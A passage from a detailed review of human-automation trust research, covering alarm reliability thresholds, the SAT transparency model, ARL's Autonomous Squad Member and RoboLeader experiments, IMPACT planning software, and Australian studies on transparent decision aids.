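Chen and her ARL colleague Michael Barnes studied false alarms and misses again in multi-robot experiments published in 2011 and 2012. Participants managed a team of four ground robots with RoboLeader, the route-planning software that Wright later used. Its recommendations were either false-alarm-prone or miss-prone, with a reliability of 60 or 90 percent. The type of error affected the tasks that needed the most visual scanning, such as finding targets and editing routes, but neither type was worse for all participants on all tasks. Attentional control was related to how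 well participants handled several tasks at once.

### The 70 percent rule

The aids in Chen and Terrence's experiment were 60 percent reliable, which is less than many designers would accept. In a review first issued in 2005 and published in a journal in 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid does harm below about 70 percent reliability. Researchers still use the figure, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) gives the critical range as 70 to 75 percent. Chen and Terrence had no unaided group, so they could not show whether their aids were better or worse than no aid.

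Dixon and colleagues included an unaided group, and the rule fits only one of their two 60 percent aids well. People with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly worse at detecting gauge failures than people with no aid, and slower. People with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure, but each group had eight people or fewer, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

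Reliability is also a poor measure of an alarm when targets are rare. If one sonar image in 100 contained a mine, Knocton and colleagues' aid would be right on 88 percent of images at its higher threshold and 76 percent at its lower one. Software that marked nothing would be right on 99 percent but find no mines.

An aid can also pass the 70 percent mark and still be of no use to someone who is already good at the task. Knocton and colleagues' aid was right on 83 percent of images, and participants using it averaged 81 to 82 percent. Without the aid, they scored 70 percent in their first block and 84 percent in a later one, so most of the aid's apparent benefit probably came from practice. A designer has to compare the aid with trained operators, because comparing it with beginners will make it look better than it is.

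In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues looked for a minimum reliability for displays that overlay symbols on a soldier's view. They had 140 university students and online workers search pictures of grassland for tanks, with icons that were right between 25 and 100 percent of the time. For half the participants the errors were misses (tanks without icons), and for the rest they were false alarms (icons over houses). False alarms hurt performance more than misses did, but the type of error had less effect on participants' ratings of trust and workload. People may therefore not notice how much a display is hurting their performance.

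However, the two halves of that experiment differed in difficulty. At 25 percent reliability, participants whose aid missed tanks had 36 tanks to find, 27 of them without icons. Participants whose aid gave false alarms had only nine tanks to find, among 27 houses with icons. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of the number of real targets.

Monfort and colleagues also explain why a rule based on reliability alone may not suit these symbols. If the display misses every target, the user sees what he would have seen without it, whereas false symbols add clutter. They cite a 2011 study by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people searched better with an aid than without one, even when it missed up to 70 percent of the targets.

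### False alarms and trust

Researchers disagree about which type of error lowers trust more. Knocton and colleagues expected more false alarms to mean less trust, because people notice false alarms more easily than misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) summarises the research as showing that misses lower trust more.

Knocton and colleagues found that doubling the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust, yet they concluded that false alarms reduced trust among participants who did not know the rate. Those participants were, however, more willing to report a mine when the aid marked more images. Participants who knew the rate behaved much the same at both thresholds and trusted the aid more than those who did not. They did so even though the published script doubled the real false-alarm figures by presenting 12 and 24 percent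 as shares of all images, when they were shares of the images without a mine.

In a 2023 mine-detection study, people received advice from a human and a machine at the same time, and the machine's false-alarm rate again did not affect trust in the machine. But beginners who get no feedback, like those in Knocton and colleagues' main trials, can't easily tell a false alarm from a mine they failed to recognise. Trained sonar operators would spot more of the machine's errors and might lose trust in it, as Knocton and colleagues acknowledge.

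People may also respond to an aid differently after using it for a while. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students do a tracking task while looking for people in a drone's photographs over 100 trials. The aid's alarms were right 70 percent of the time, and its silences were right 84 percent of the time. Students could check the photographs before responding, but only by leaving the tracking task. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the rate at which they followed the aid without checking rose from 29 to 54 percent for alarms and from 44 to 65 percent for silences.

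The averages hide large differences between students. By the last quarter, about 15 students followed nearly every alarm without checking, and about as many almost never did so. An aid designed for the average user would have suited few of them. The students' scores for detecting threats hardly changed, while their tracking scores rose by almost 30 percent. Those who followed the aid may have been using it to save attention for tracking.

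### Choosing a threshold

A designer can start from the costs of the two errors. If *q* is the share of images or scenes with a target, lowering the threshold is worth it when

*q* × (extra share of targets detected) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *q*) × (extra share of false alarms) × (cost of a false alarm).

Knocton and colleagues' lower threshold adds 12 percentage points to both the share of mines detected and the share of mine-free images falsely marked. If one image in 100 contains a mine, the lower threshold is worth using only if a missed mine is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For a ship's crew it surely is, so the change is worthwhile as long as someone checks every mark.

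The lower threshold marks 90 percent of mines and the higher one 78 percent, but the lower one can lose this advantage if operators start to skip marks. If operators examine every mark at the higher threshold, they must examine at least 87 percent of the marks on real mines at the lower one to find as many mines. Dixon and colleagues' participants agreed with 93 percent of true alarms when 44 percent of all alarms were false, which would be enough. But at one mine in 100 images, about 96 percent of the marks would be false. In the alarm experiments by Dixon, Chen, Knocton, Schuler and their colleagues, a third to a half of the trials or events involved a real target, so none of them shows what operators would do when targets are this rare. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their favourable result to rare events.

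False alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment mainly slowed people down. People still answered true alarms, but more than a second later than those with the perfect aid. An analyst with a sonar image can wait that long, but a gunner with an enemy taking aim at him may not be able to. The case for a low threshold is therefore strongest where users have time to check each alarm.

It is also stronger when users are too busy to search for themselves. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, students with low attentional control scores had the lowest detection rate, 40 percent, when they used the miss-prone aid while steering the robot. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found that people were less likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their own workload was higher than usual. The alarm threshold could therefore drop when the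 gunner takes over the robot's controls. This would be easier to justify than setting the threshold from a questionnaire score, because the evidence for using scores comes from 24 students. But participants also spotted fewer civilians when they had the false-alarm-prone aid, which matters a great deal if the gunner is about to fire.

Wickens and Colcombe tested an alarm that might avoid the choice between false alarms and misses by adding a milder warning for doubtful cases, when an aircraft would pass close to the limit. It brought no general benefit, and in the first of their two experiments pilots steered slightly worse with it than with a simple alarm.

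## The Autonomous Squad Member and how much a robot should reveal

An operator learns from an alarm only that a target may be present. A robot that moves with an infantry squad also chooses routes and reacts to danger, so soldiers have to judge whole courses of action, often without having seen what the robot's sensors detected. ARL ran three experiments with a simulated robot, the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), to study how much of its reasoning such a robot should display.

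The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a small ground robot that carries supplies to a rally point. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes how the robot selects its actions. It ranks competing "motivators", such as completing the mission or staying fit for later missions, based on its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what the squad seems to be doing. Then it picks an action and predicts how much of its resources the action will use.

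### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues based the SAT model on human factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness. In that account, people perceive the things around them, comprehend what those things mean together, and project what will happen next. The SAT model lists what a display has to reveal for a person to perceive, comprehend and project in this way when working with a robot. The messages below are invented examples set on the patrol from Boyce and colleagues' opening scene.

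| SAT level | What the display reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | "Leaving the main path for the path under the ledge. Battery at 60 percent." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Mortars hit the main path 20 minutes ago. The ledge gives cover." |
| 3 | Predicted result and uncertainty | "Arrival ten minutes late, battery at 35 percent. The far end of the path may be blocked." |

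The soldier learns from the level 1 message that the robot has changed course. The level 2 message lets him check the reason against what he knows, for instance that the mortar crew has since withdrawn. The level 3 message lets him decide whether the squad can spare ten minutes. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) point out in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* that uncertainty is an addition to Endsley's scheme.

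Endsley's levels build on one another, because people can't comprehend what they haven't perceived, but the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a soldier in a hurry may need only the plan and the expected result. None of the ASM experiments tested that combination, and the two that compared SAT levels added predictions only to displays that already included reasons.

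### Two-way transparency

In the original model, information passes only from the robot to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended it so that the person also gives the robot goals, reasons and expectations, and each has a record of who is responsible for what. Suppose the display shows that the robot is taking a longer route to save its battery. A soldier who knows that a fresh battery is waiting at the rally point could tell the robot to ignore that constraint. Without the displayed reason, the soldier might not realise the longer route was unnecessary.

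They call the extended version the dynamic SAT model because a change at one level affects the others. In one example, a vehicle on its way to a sign gets stuck in mud. It is no longer where it predicted it would be, so its new goal is to get out of the mud, and its reasons and predictions change too. A soldier who read the display a minute earlier would now be wrong about the vehicle's goal, reasons and predictions.

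In an early ASM design, the robot requested more information about signal strength by displaying a blue icon of a cell tower. A later version showed what the robot inferred the squad was doing, so soldiers could see when it was wrong, but they could not correct it through the display. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls for this and test them in a future study. The three experiments tested only what people made of information from the robot.

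### Zones on a map

In the first experiment, Boyce and colleagues showed the levels on a map. The status-only display had four icons, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red. The middle display added red zones for possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green zones for supporting fire, clear signals or easy ground. The fullest display added a second set of icons for the robot's expected condition at the end of the route, and made a zone partly see-through if the robot was uncertain about it.

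The 45 students answered eight questions about the robot, each question 18 times. On the four questions used for the main comparison of situation awareness, students averaged 78 percent with the status-only display, 78 percent with the middle one and 76 percent with the fullest. A test of all four questions together still found a difference between displays (p = 0.014), because it accounts for the pattern of scores across questions. Students with the status-only display did best at saying which resources were green, and students with the middle display did best at saying which had last run down. None of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The averages show no rise in awareness with each level, though Boyce and colleagues count the result as partial support for their prediction that there would be one.

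The gap was much larger on the question of why the robot's resources had fallen. Students scored 31 percent with the status-only display, 86 percent with the middle one and 79 percent with the fullest. But the status-only display did not show the cause, so the right answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues judged this unfair and left the question out of the comparison.

On the modified Jian scale, where trust rose only with the middle display, the display accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how trust changed (η² = 0.137). No two displays differed significantly. The average scores, on a scale from 11 to 77, also suggest a less interesting explanation for the pattern.

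| Display | Trust before the task | Trust after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

The groups with the two richer displays finished with trust scores less than a point apart. Trust rose in only one of them, mainly because the group with the fullest display had started four points higher. Cha and colleagues later wrote that trust was higher with status and reasons than with either of the other displays, but the scores after the task don't support the comparison with the fullest display.

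Students with the fullest display may also have ignored much of it. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of these 15 students named the current status icons, and none named the predicted status icons or the uncertain zones. With the middle display, 11 students named the zones and 5 named the status icons. If students with the fullest display ignored its predictions, those predictions could not have raised or lowered their trust much.

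### Icons "at a glance"

ARL redesigned the display before the second experiment. A small panel in the top left corner, which the researchers called an "at a glance" module, now showed the main information as icons. One icon showed the robot's current goal or action, and another showed the top motivator behind it, such as time or resources. The panel also showed the predicted outcome, with red squares for how much of a resource the robot would lose. For example, one solid square and one see-through square beside a battery meant that the robot would certainly lose one level of charge and might lose another.

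Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues published the first results in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016). Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen followed with a longer paper, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (2017). Cha and colleagues treat the two papers as reports of one experiment, so the second does not count as a replication of the first.

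Sixty university participants monitored the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each used four displays, in an order that varied between participants. The simplest display showed only the goal. The others added the motivator, then the predicted outcome, then the uncertainty about that outcome.

Participants trusted the robot more when the panel included the predicted outcome than when it showed only the goal, or only the goal and motivator. The display accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust (η² = 0.097). Adding the predicted outcome also improved two parts of situation awareness, with effect sizes of 0.061 and 0.066. Participants understood the robot's reasons better than with the goal and motivator alone, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the simpler panels. Their knowledge of its current state did not differ between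 displays, nor did their ratings of workload or usability.

The better predictions are unsurprising, since participants could repeat the robot's own prediction, which the panel displayed. The better understanding of reasons is stronger evidence that the panel helped, because the simpler panel already showed the motivator icon. Perhaps a motivator such as "save resources" makes more sense to someone who can also see how much charge the robot is predicted to lose.

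Average trust fell slightly when uncertainty was added to the display. Cha and colleagues conclude that uncertainty seemed to cancel the gains from the other information, because trust with the fullest display was not significantly higher than with the two simplest. But it was not significantly lower than with the best display either, so it remains unclear whether uncertainty reduced trust a little or not at all.

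### Why the two experiments differ

Trust rose when the display added reasons in the first experiment and when it added predictions in the second. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "reasons" meant different things in the two experiments. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, reasons were the hazards and advantages on the map. In the second, "reasons" meant a single icon for the top motivator, and all four displays included the robot's view of its surroundings. People with the simplest display therefore already had some of the information that Boyce and colleagues' middle group got from the zones on the map.

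The predictions differed too. In 2015 they were shown together with uncertainty, as a second set of icons that looked like the status icons. Selkowitz and colleagues tested predictions separately from uncertainty and showed them as a few squares next to the relevant resource. The improvement could therefore be due to clearer graphics as much as to the kind of information. Cha and colleagues say that how a display presents information matters as well as its content.

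The second experiment was also much more sensitive to differences between displays. Every participant used every display, so differences between people, like the four-point gap at the start of the first experiment, could not be mistaken for effects of the displays. Boyce and colleagues had 15 people per display, so their comparisons of two groups would have missed a true difference of nine points on the trust scale about half the time.

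However, each participant saw four versions of the panel and could tell which ones contained more, so they may have rated the robot higher just because the researchers had added something. This is more likely to affect trust ratings than answers to factual questions about the robot, so the gain in understanding is somewhat more convincing than the gain in trust, even though it is smaller.

### A robot that misreads the squad

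Neither experiment varied how often the robot was right. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied both the robot's reliability and the depth of its explanations. The Army Research Laboratory ran this last ASM study with the University of Central Florida and described it in *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019).

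Participants had to monitor simulated squads of soldiers, each with a robot, as they moved along a training course, and evaluate the robot. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events along the way, but the unreliable robot sometimes mistook one event for another. For example, when the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot classed this as taking cover from enemy fire and began evasive action, although it should have gone round the obstacle.

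The robot always showed its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. In some trials, a second panel also showed the logic behind each of these. Its icons could represent things the robot had detected, such as soldiers lying down or a loud noise, or internal concerns, such as saving energy or protecting its machinery. The less transparent display was therefore already similar to the one that had worked best in the second experiment, and the study did not test a robot that gave no reasons.

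Participants who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and rated it less reliable than participants who never saw one. Their reliability ratings stayed lower after the errors stopped, but rose slowly as long as the robot kept performing correctly. Their confidence in their own judgment of its reliability stayed lower for the rest of the trials. They also found the robot less intelligent, likable, safe and animate. The deeper explanations did not prevent these effects.

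Neither transparency nor reliability affected workload, task performance, or how well participants understood the robot's current state and reasons. Cha and colleagues think this is probably because the task took very little effort.

The two ARL accounts describe the design differently. Cha and colleagues, who wrote before the paper came out, say that every participant experienced every condition. The Army article compares people who saw an error with people who never did, which would be impossible if everyone had watched the unreliable robot from start to finish. The most likely explanation is that transparency varied from trial to trial while reliability varied between participants. Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it's hard to say how much trust fell.

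### Slow recovery after one error

Cha and colleagues describe the effect of errors on perceived reliability as "profound and lasting". It may still have been reasonable. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion and treats every level of reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after watching *n* events with *k* errors, he should put the chance that the robot gets the next event right at

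(*n* − *k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

| Events watched | Estimate after one error | Estimate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 83% | 92% |
| 20 | 91% | 95% |
| 40 | 95% | 98% |

The observer who saw an error slowly raises his estimate, but in every row he still expects failure twice as often as the other observer. He should also be less sure of his estimate. After 20 events, its standard deviation is about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 for someone who saw no error. This simple model reproduces the slow recovery and lower confidence that ARL found, without assuming that people overreact to the error.

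So a designer should try to reverse a lasting drop in trust only if people rate the robot well below its actual record, as the students Dzindolet and colleagues tested appear to have done with a good aid. The same condition applies to trust repair, such as the apologies that Dutch researchers studied after a drone's mistake, because an apology that raises trust in an unreliable robot could do harm.

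### Where deeper reasoning raised trust

The deeper explanations did raise trust in one function, the robot's collecting or filtering of information. Boyce and colleagues had earlier asked students about their trust in four functions separately: gathering and filtering information, analysing and displaying it, suggesting or making decisions, and carrying out actions. The students trusted the robot least with decisions, whichever display they used. In the later study, explaining the robot's logic did not raise trust in its decisions.

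Wright suggests that detailed explanations may offset some of the effects of unreliable automation for specific tasks. In the crawling example, the robot correctly detected that the soldiers were lying down but drew the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees the icon for "squad lying down" can tell that the sensors worked and the interpretation failed, and so has good reason to trust the robot's information but doubt its decisions.

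A less favourable explanation is that more icons simply made the robot look better informed, so participants trusted its information more even when its sensors were at fault. To test which explanation is right, researchers could give some participants a robot that fails to detect the soldiers and others a robot that detects them but misinterprets what they are doing. If people are using the robot's explanations well, the deeper display should lower their trust in the first robot's information and raise it in the second's.

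### Raising trust and calibrating it

Suppose people with a plain display rate their trust in a good robot at 70 and in a poor one at 50. If a new display raises the ratings to 80 and 60, people trust both robots more but distinguish them no better than before. If it instead changes the ratings to 80 and 40, average trust stays at 60, but the difference between the robots doubles, so people are distinguishing them better.

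The first two ASM experiments did not compare a more reliable robot with a less reliable one, so they could detect only whether trust rose or fell. Selkowitz and colleagues' result shows that people who see predicted outcomes report more trust, but not that the robot deserved that trust. Trust was slightly lower when participants saw uncertainty information, and Cha and colleagues suggest that this information may have helped them calibrate their trust. But researchers can't tell whether a rise or a fall in trust reflects better calibration unless they know which level of trust was right.

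In Wright and colleagues' study, people trusted the reliable robot more than the unreliable one, so their trust responded to performance, at least between robots. According to the Army Research Laboratory, this happened regardless of how much the robot explained, which suggests that the more detailed panel did little to widen the gap in trust.

It had little chance to do so because the soldiers on the course always reacted correctly, so participants could spot an error by comparing the robot with the squad. On a real patrol, the soldiers may not know the right response either, and an explanation could be the only sign of the robot's mistake. An observer who learned from the crawling incident that the robot confuses crawling with taking cover could doubt it whenever the squad got down and trust it the rest of the time.

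A single rating of overall trust would not measure this kind of calibration. ARL's experiments on planning assistants for several unmanned vehicles also used the SAT model. Participants could accept or reject the assistants' recommendations, some of which were wrong.

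## Software that plans for several unmanned vehicles

Software that plans routes or assigns jobs makes it easier for one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles. The supervisor accepts or rejects each plan, so researchers can observe calibration in behaviour, which they could not do in the first two ASM experiments. ARL ran two series of such experiments, and Australian researchers have since tested similar tasks.

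### A convoy and a reason to turn off

The first series used RoboLeader, the route-planning software that ARL had earlier made prone to false alarms or misses. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on how much of its reasoning the software should reveal. Each had 60 participants, with an average age of about 21, recruited from students and local people at the University of Central Florida.

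In the convoy task described earlier, each participant rode through a simulated town in a manned vehicle, accompanied by a drone and a ground robot. On three missions of about half an hour each, icons on the map marked possible hazards ahead, and RoboLeader proposed a detour around each one. Messages from a commander told the participant whether the hazard was real or had cleared. If it had cleared, the participant was supposed to reject the detour. Over the three missions, RoboLeader made 12 right proposals and 6 wrong ones. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions.

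The researchers gave each participant one of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended a change of route. The second also gave the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third added the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants who received no reason accepted 54 percent of the wrong proposals. Those who received a reason accepted 19 percent (p = 0.001). Those who received both the reason and the report's age accepted 44 percent, significantly more than with the reason alone (p = 0.016). Adding the report's age thus undid about 70 percent of the improvement. Two of the 20 people given no reason rejected every wrong proposal, compared with nine of those given a reason and six of those who also saw the report's age.

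People who were given a reason were better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, with d′, calculated from the group averages, rising from 1.4 to 2.2. This reflected more than a general reluctance to accept detours, since they rejected 9 percent of the right proposals, against 7 percent for people without a reason. In Dzindolet and colleagues' slide experiments, by contrast, the explanation made people more willing to depend on both good and bad aids. RoboLeader's reasons concerned the particular hazard ahead, so participants could compare each one with the commander's messages.

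A designer who relied only on questionnaire ratings would have chosen one of the two messages that led to worse decisions. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, people given the reason alone averaged 54, compared with 59 for those given no reason and 62 for those who also saw the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant. People given the reason alone also rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than either of the other groups did.

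### What a wrong acceptance cost

Wright and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong proposal as complacent behaviour, although in the first experiment these acceptances did the convoy little harm. The researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting a wrong proposal led to an unnecessary detour, while rejecting a right one sent the convoy towards a confirmed hazard. A participant who had missed or forgotten the commander's message therefore had good reason to accept.

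Caution may therefore account for some of the 54 percent. It can't explain why the three groups differed, since the costs were the same for all of them, but it does make the figure a less clear measure of how much people overtrust software that gives no reasons.

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour, so wrongly accepting it could lead the convoy into danger. RoboLeader's longer messages now covered every icon on both routes and how much weight each had in the recommendation.

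| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong proposals accepted | Right proposals rejected | Correct decisions out of 18 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route only | Recommendation | 54% | 7% | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Original route only | With reason | 19% | 9% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Original route only | With reason and age | 44% | 6% | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 17% | 31% | 13.2 | 1.5 |
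| Both routes | With reasons | 15% | 32% | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Both routes | With reasons and age | 25% | 26% | 13.4 | 1.3 |

Wright and colleagues compare the two groups that were given no reasons and conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency by itself. Acceptances of wrong proposals fell from 54 to 17 percent (p < 0.001), but rejections of right proposals rose from 7 to 31 percent, and d′, which measures how well people tell good detours from bad ones, hardly improved. People had mostly become less willing to accept detours, which makes sense once a detour can be dangerous.

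Someone who accepted every proposal would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. All three groups in the second experiment did only slightly better than that, and worse than any group in the first. The comparison shows that overtrust can fall while disuse rises. It doesn't show that hiding the extra hazards is better, because those hazards made the choice harder.

Giving participants reasons made no significant difference in the second experiment. Perhaps participants who could see the hazards on both routes learned little from a message that listed them again. RoboLeader's weighting of the hazards was new to them, but it didn't help them spot the wrong proposals.

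### Too much information, or the wrong kind?

The rise in wrong acceptances with the longest message is ARL's best-known evidence that a display can show too much. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already described the same pattern, but this conference paper appears to cover the first experiment, so it is not a separate confirmation. In the second experiment, wrong acceptances were again more common with the longest message, 25 percent against 15, but the difference was not significant. The data are compatible with no effect or with an increase almost as large as in the first experiment.

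According to the full report, the first result may have occurred because participants had too much to take in or because the age of the report was ambiguous. Wright and colleagues favour overload in their eye-movement paper. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) link the increase in complacent behaviour to increased effort.

Yet the ratings in the full report give little evidence of overload. In the first experiment, people who received the longest message rated their effort at 72 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 71 for people who received only the reason. The first group also reported less time pressure (46 against 62) and less frustration (34 against 49), though neither difference met the stricter threshold that the researchers set because they were testing six ratings. Eye measurements from the 36 people with complete data showed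 no significant difference between the groups.

Low ratings could mean that people had stopped checking RoboLeader's proposals. Wright and colleagues suggest something like this, because people with the longest message did best on questions about what was around the convoy. Those people may have neglected the route decisions to watch the surroundings, but they found no more threats in the camera feeds than anyone else did.

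The other explanation is ambiguity, which could apply even if participants were not overloaded. The researchers told participants what the age meant but not how to use it. If hazards disappear at a constant rate and half of them are gone after *h* hours, the chance that a hazard reported *t* hours ago is still there is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Age of the report | Still there if half clear within 1 hour | Still there if half clear within 12 hours |
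|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 79% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 71% |

A participant could reasonably ignore a traffic jam reported six hours ago, but perhaps not a buried bomb. Without some idea of *h*, participants could not tell whether a report's age was a reason to heed it or ignore it. A recent report might also have looked more trustworthy than the commander's message that the hazard had cleared, even though the commander was right. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group a rule for using the age and another group a message of the same length with an irrelevant number.

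People may decide quickly because they haven't thought about a proposal or because they find it easy, so decision times alone don't show whether they were complacent. Wright and colleagues treat a quick decision as a possible sign of complacency, but in the first experiment the group that wrongly accepted the fewest proposals made those mistakes fastest, taking 6 seconds on average compared with 8 in the other two groups.

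Giving reasons added no measurable time in the first experiment, where decisions took about 8 seconds whatever the message. In the second, decisions took about 11 seconds without reasons and 12.5 with them, but the difference was not significant. The time spent deciding did not affect the convoy because the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a proposal, whereas a real convoy would keep moving.

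The longest messages may also have made people worse at finding threats. In the second experiment, people who received them found 40 threats on average, compared with 48 for people whose messages gave reasons but not the age of the report (p = 0.052).

### Two plans for each mission

ARL's other series was part of the IMPACT programme (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies). A UxV is any unmanned vehicle that flies, drives or floats. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of UxVs through a computer interface. For each mission, a software assistant recommended one plan and offered an alternative.

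In an invented example of the operator's task, a fishing boat has stopped near the fuel pier of a base, and the commander wants it identified within five minutes. The assistant recommends plan A, which sends a drone, and offers plan B, which sends an unmanned patrol boat. The assistant has not accounted for the low cloud over the harbour described in an intelligence report.

| Information displayed | What the operator sees |
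|---|---|
| Plans only | A: drone from the airstrip. B: patrol boat from the north dock. |
| Reasons added | A ranks first for speed. Its camera needs clear air below 300 metres. |
| Predictions and uncertainty added | A arrives in 3 minutes and B in 4½. Picture quality from A is uncertain. |

When the software shows only its plans, the operator must remember what each vehicle's camera can do. When it also shows its reasons, the operator can see that plan A depends on clear air, which the intelligence report contradicts. The predictions show that the patrol boat will also arrive in time. The operator picks plan B, and the researchers score this as a correct rejection of plan A.

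In the real experiment, every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the assistant's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence. Someone who always took the first plan would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. Having participants choose between two plans also avoids a problem with scoring only the final decision, because someone who rejects a bad first plan cannot then invent another bad one.

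Participants made better choices when the display showed more information. They also trusted the assistant more and rated it more usable, while their workload and response time did not increase. The better choices matter more than the increase in trust because they show that people used the extra information. However, each person saw only three wrong recommendations at each display level, so their score for rejecting them could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, which is too coarse to measure any individual's calibration well.

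This experiment found no sign that the fullest display brought complacency back. One difference from RoboLeader is that IMPACT's extra information was directly relevant to the operator's choice. An operator who knows the deadline can immediately use a predicted arrival time, whereas RoboLeader's participants had to guess what the age of a report implied.

### Displaying uncertainty

The fullest display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which of the two had helped. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), part of the later IMPACT work, looked at uncertainty more closely. It evaluated a revised interface with a focus group, an experiment and flash tests, in which people see a screen only briefly. Usability seemed to fall when the interface displayed uncertainty, but people performed better and used its key parts more.

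Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again had participants manage a mixed team of vehicles, this time to defend a base. They examined performance, response time, workload and trust calibration. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding uncertainty information to an interface did not increase operators' trust any further, and that people can benefit from a more transparent agent without a heavier workload.

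Average trust may have stayed level because operators trusted uncertain plans less and more certain ones more, or because they ignored the uncertainty. Performance increased in the 2016 evaluation, which suggests that they did not ignore it.

As with RoboLeader, people made better decisions with the version they found less usable. Showing uncertainty gives operators more to think about, which is unpleasant but sometimes necessary. Designers who test an interface mainly by asking users whether they like it would be inclined to remove the uncertainty information.

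### Australian tests with one vehicle per mission

Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia and his colleagues, some of them defence scientists, have tested transparency in a simpler task. Participants choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, with advice from an aid that is sometimes wrong. A more transparent display shows more of how the aid reached its advice.

The benefit for accuracy has mostly replicated. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that people with the more transparent display judged the aid's advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Reviews of the wider research also find that transparency can improve accuracy without adding time or effort. It may save time in this task because people who can see how the aid compared the vehicles don't have to work out the comparison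 themselves.

One exception is *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023). Participants could pay a small financial penalty to check the aid's advice with a calculator, and some decisions had more money at stake than others. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led people to use the calculator less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. When more money was at stake, they checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice, whichever display they had.

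In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft found that the effect of transparency changed when participants had a second task to do at the same time. Transparency improved accuracy for participants without the second task. Among those with it, people who had the more transparent display decided faster and trusted the aid more, but they also became more inclined to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Busy people may treat a detailed explanation they haven't read closely as a sign that the aid is competent.

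Soldiers will seldom have only one thing to do. RoboLeader's participants also had several tasks, and being given a reason for a proposal still helped them in the first experiment. But the simulation paused while they considered a proposal, so they could put everything else aside. Neither ARL's result nor the Australian one, which came from people with a single task, shows that a reason would help a vehicle commander who has to keep watching the road.

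### When reliability changes

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 65 percent of the time with one that was right 90 percent of the time. When the aids were less transparent, people were more likely to reject good advice from the less reliable one. Greater transparency eliminated this difference, but people still accepted too much of the more reliable aid's wrong advice.

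The error rates of the two aids help explain the second result. Over 100 missions, the poorer aid makes 35 errors and the better one makes 10, so a person who checks every piece of advice finds an error about once in three checks with the poorer aid and once in ten with the better one. Someone with limited time will reasonably check the better aid less, and an explanation can't help people find errors if they have stopped checking.

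An aid's reliability can also vary from one answer to the next, so Tatasciore and colleagues told some participants on each mission whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Overall, this did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with greater transparency. When told the aid was only "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer to decide.

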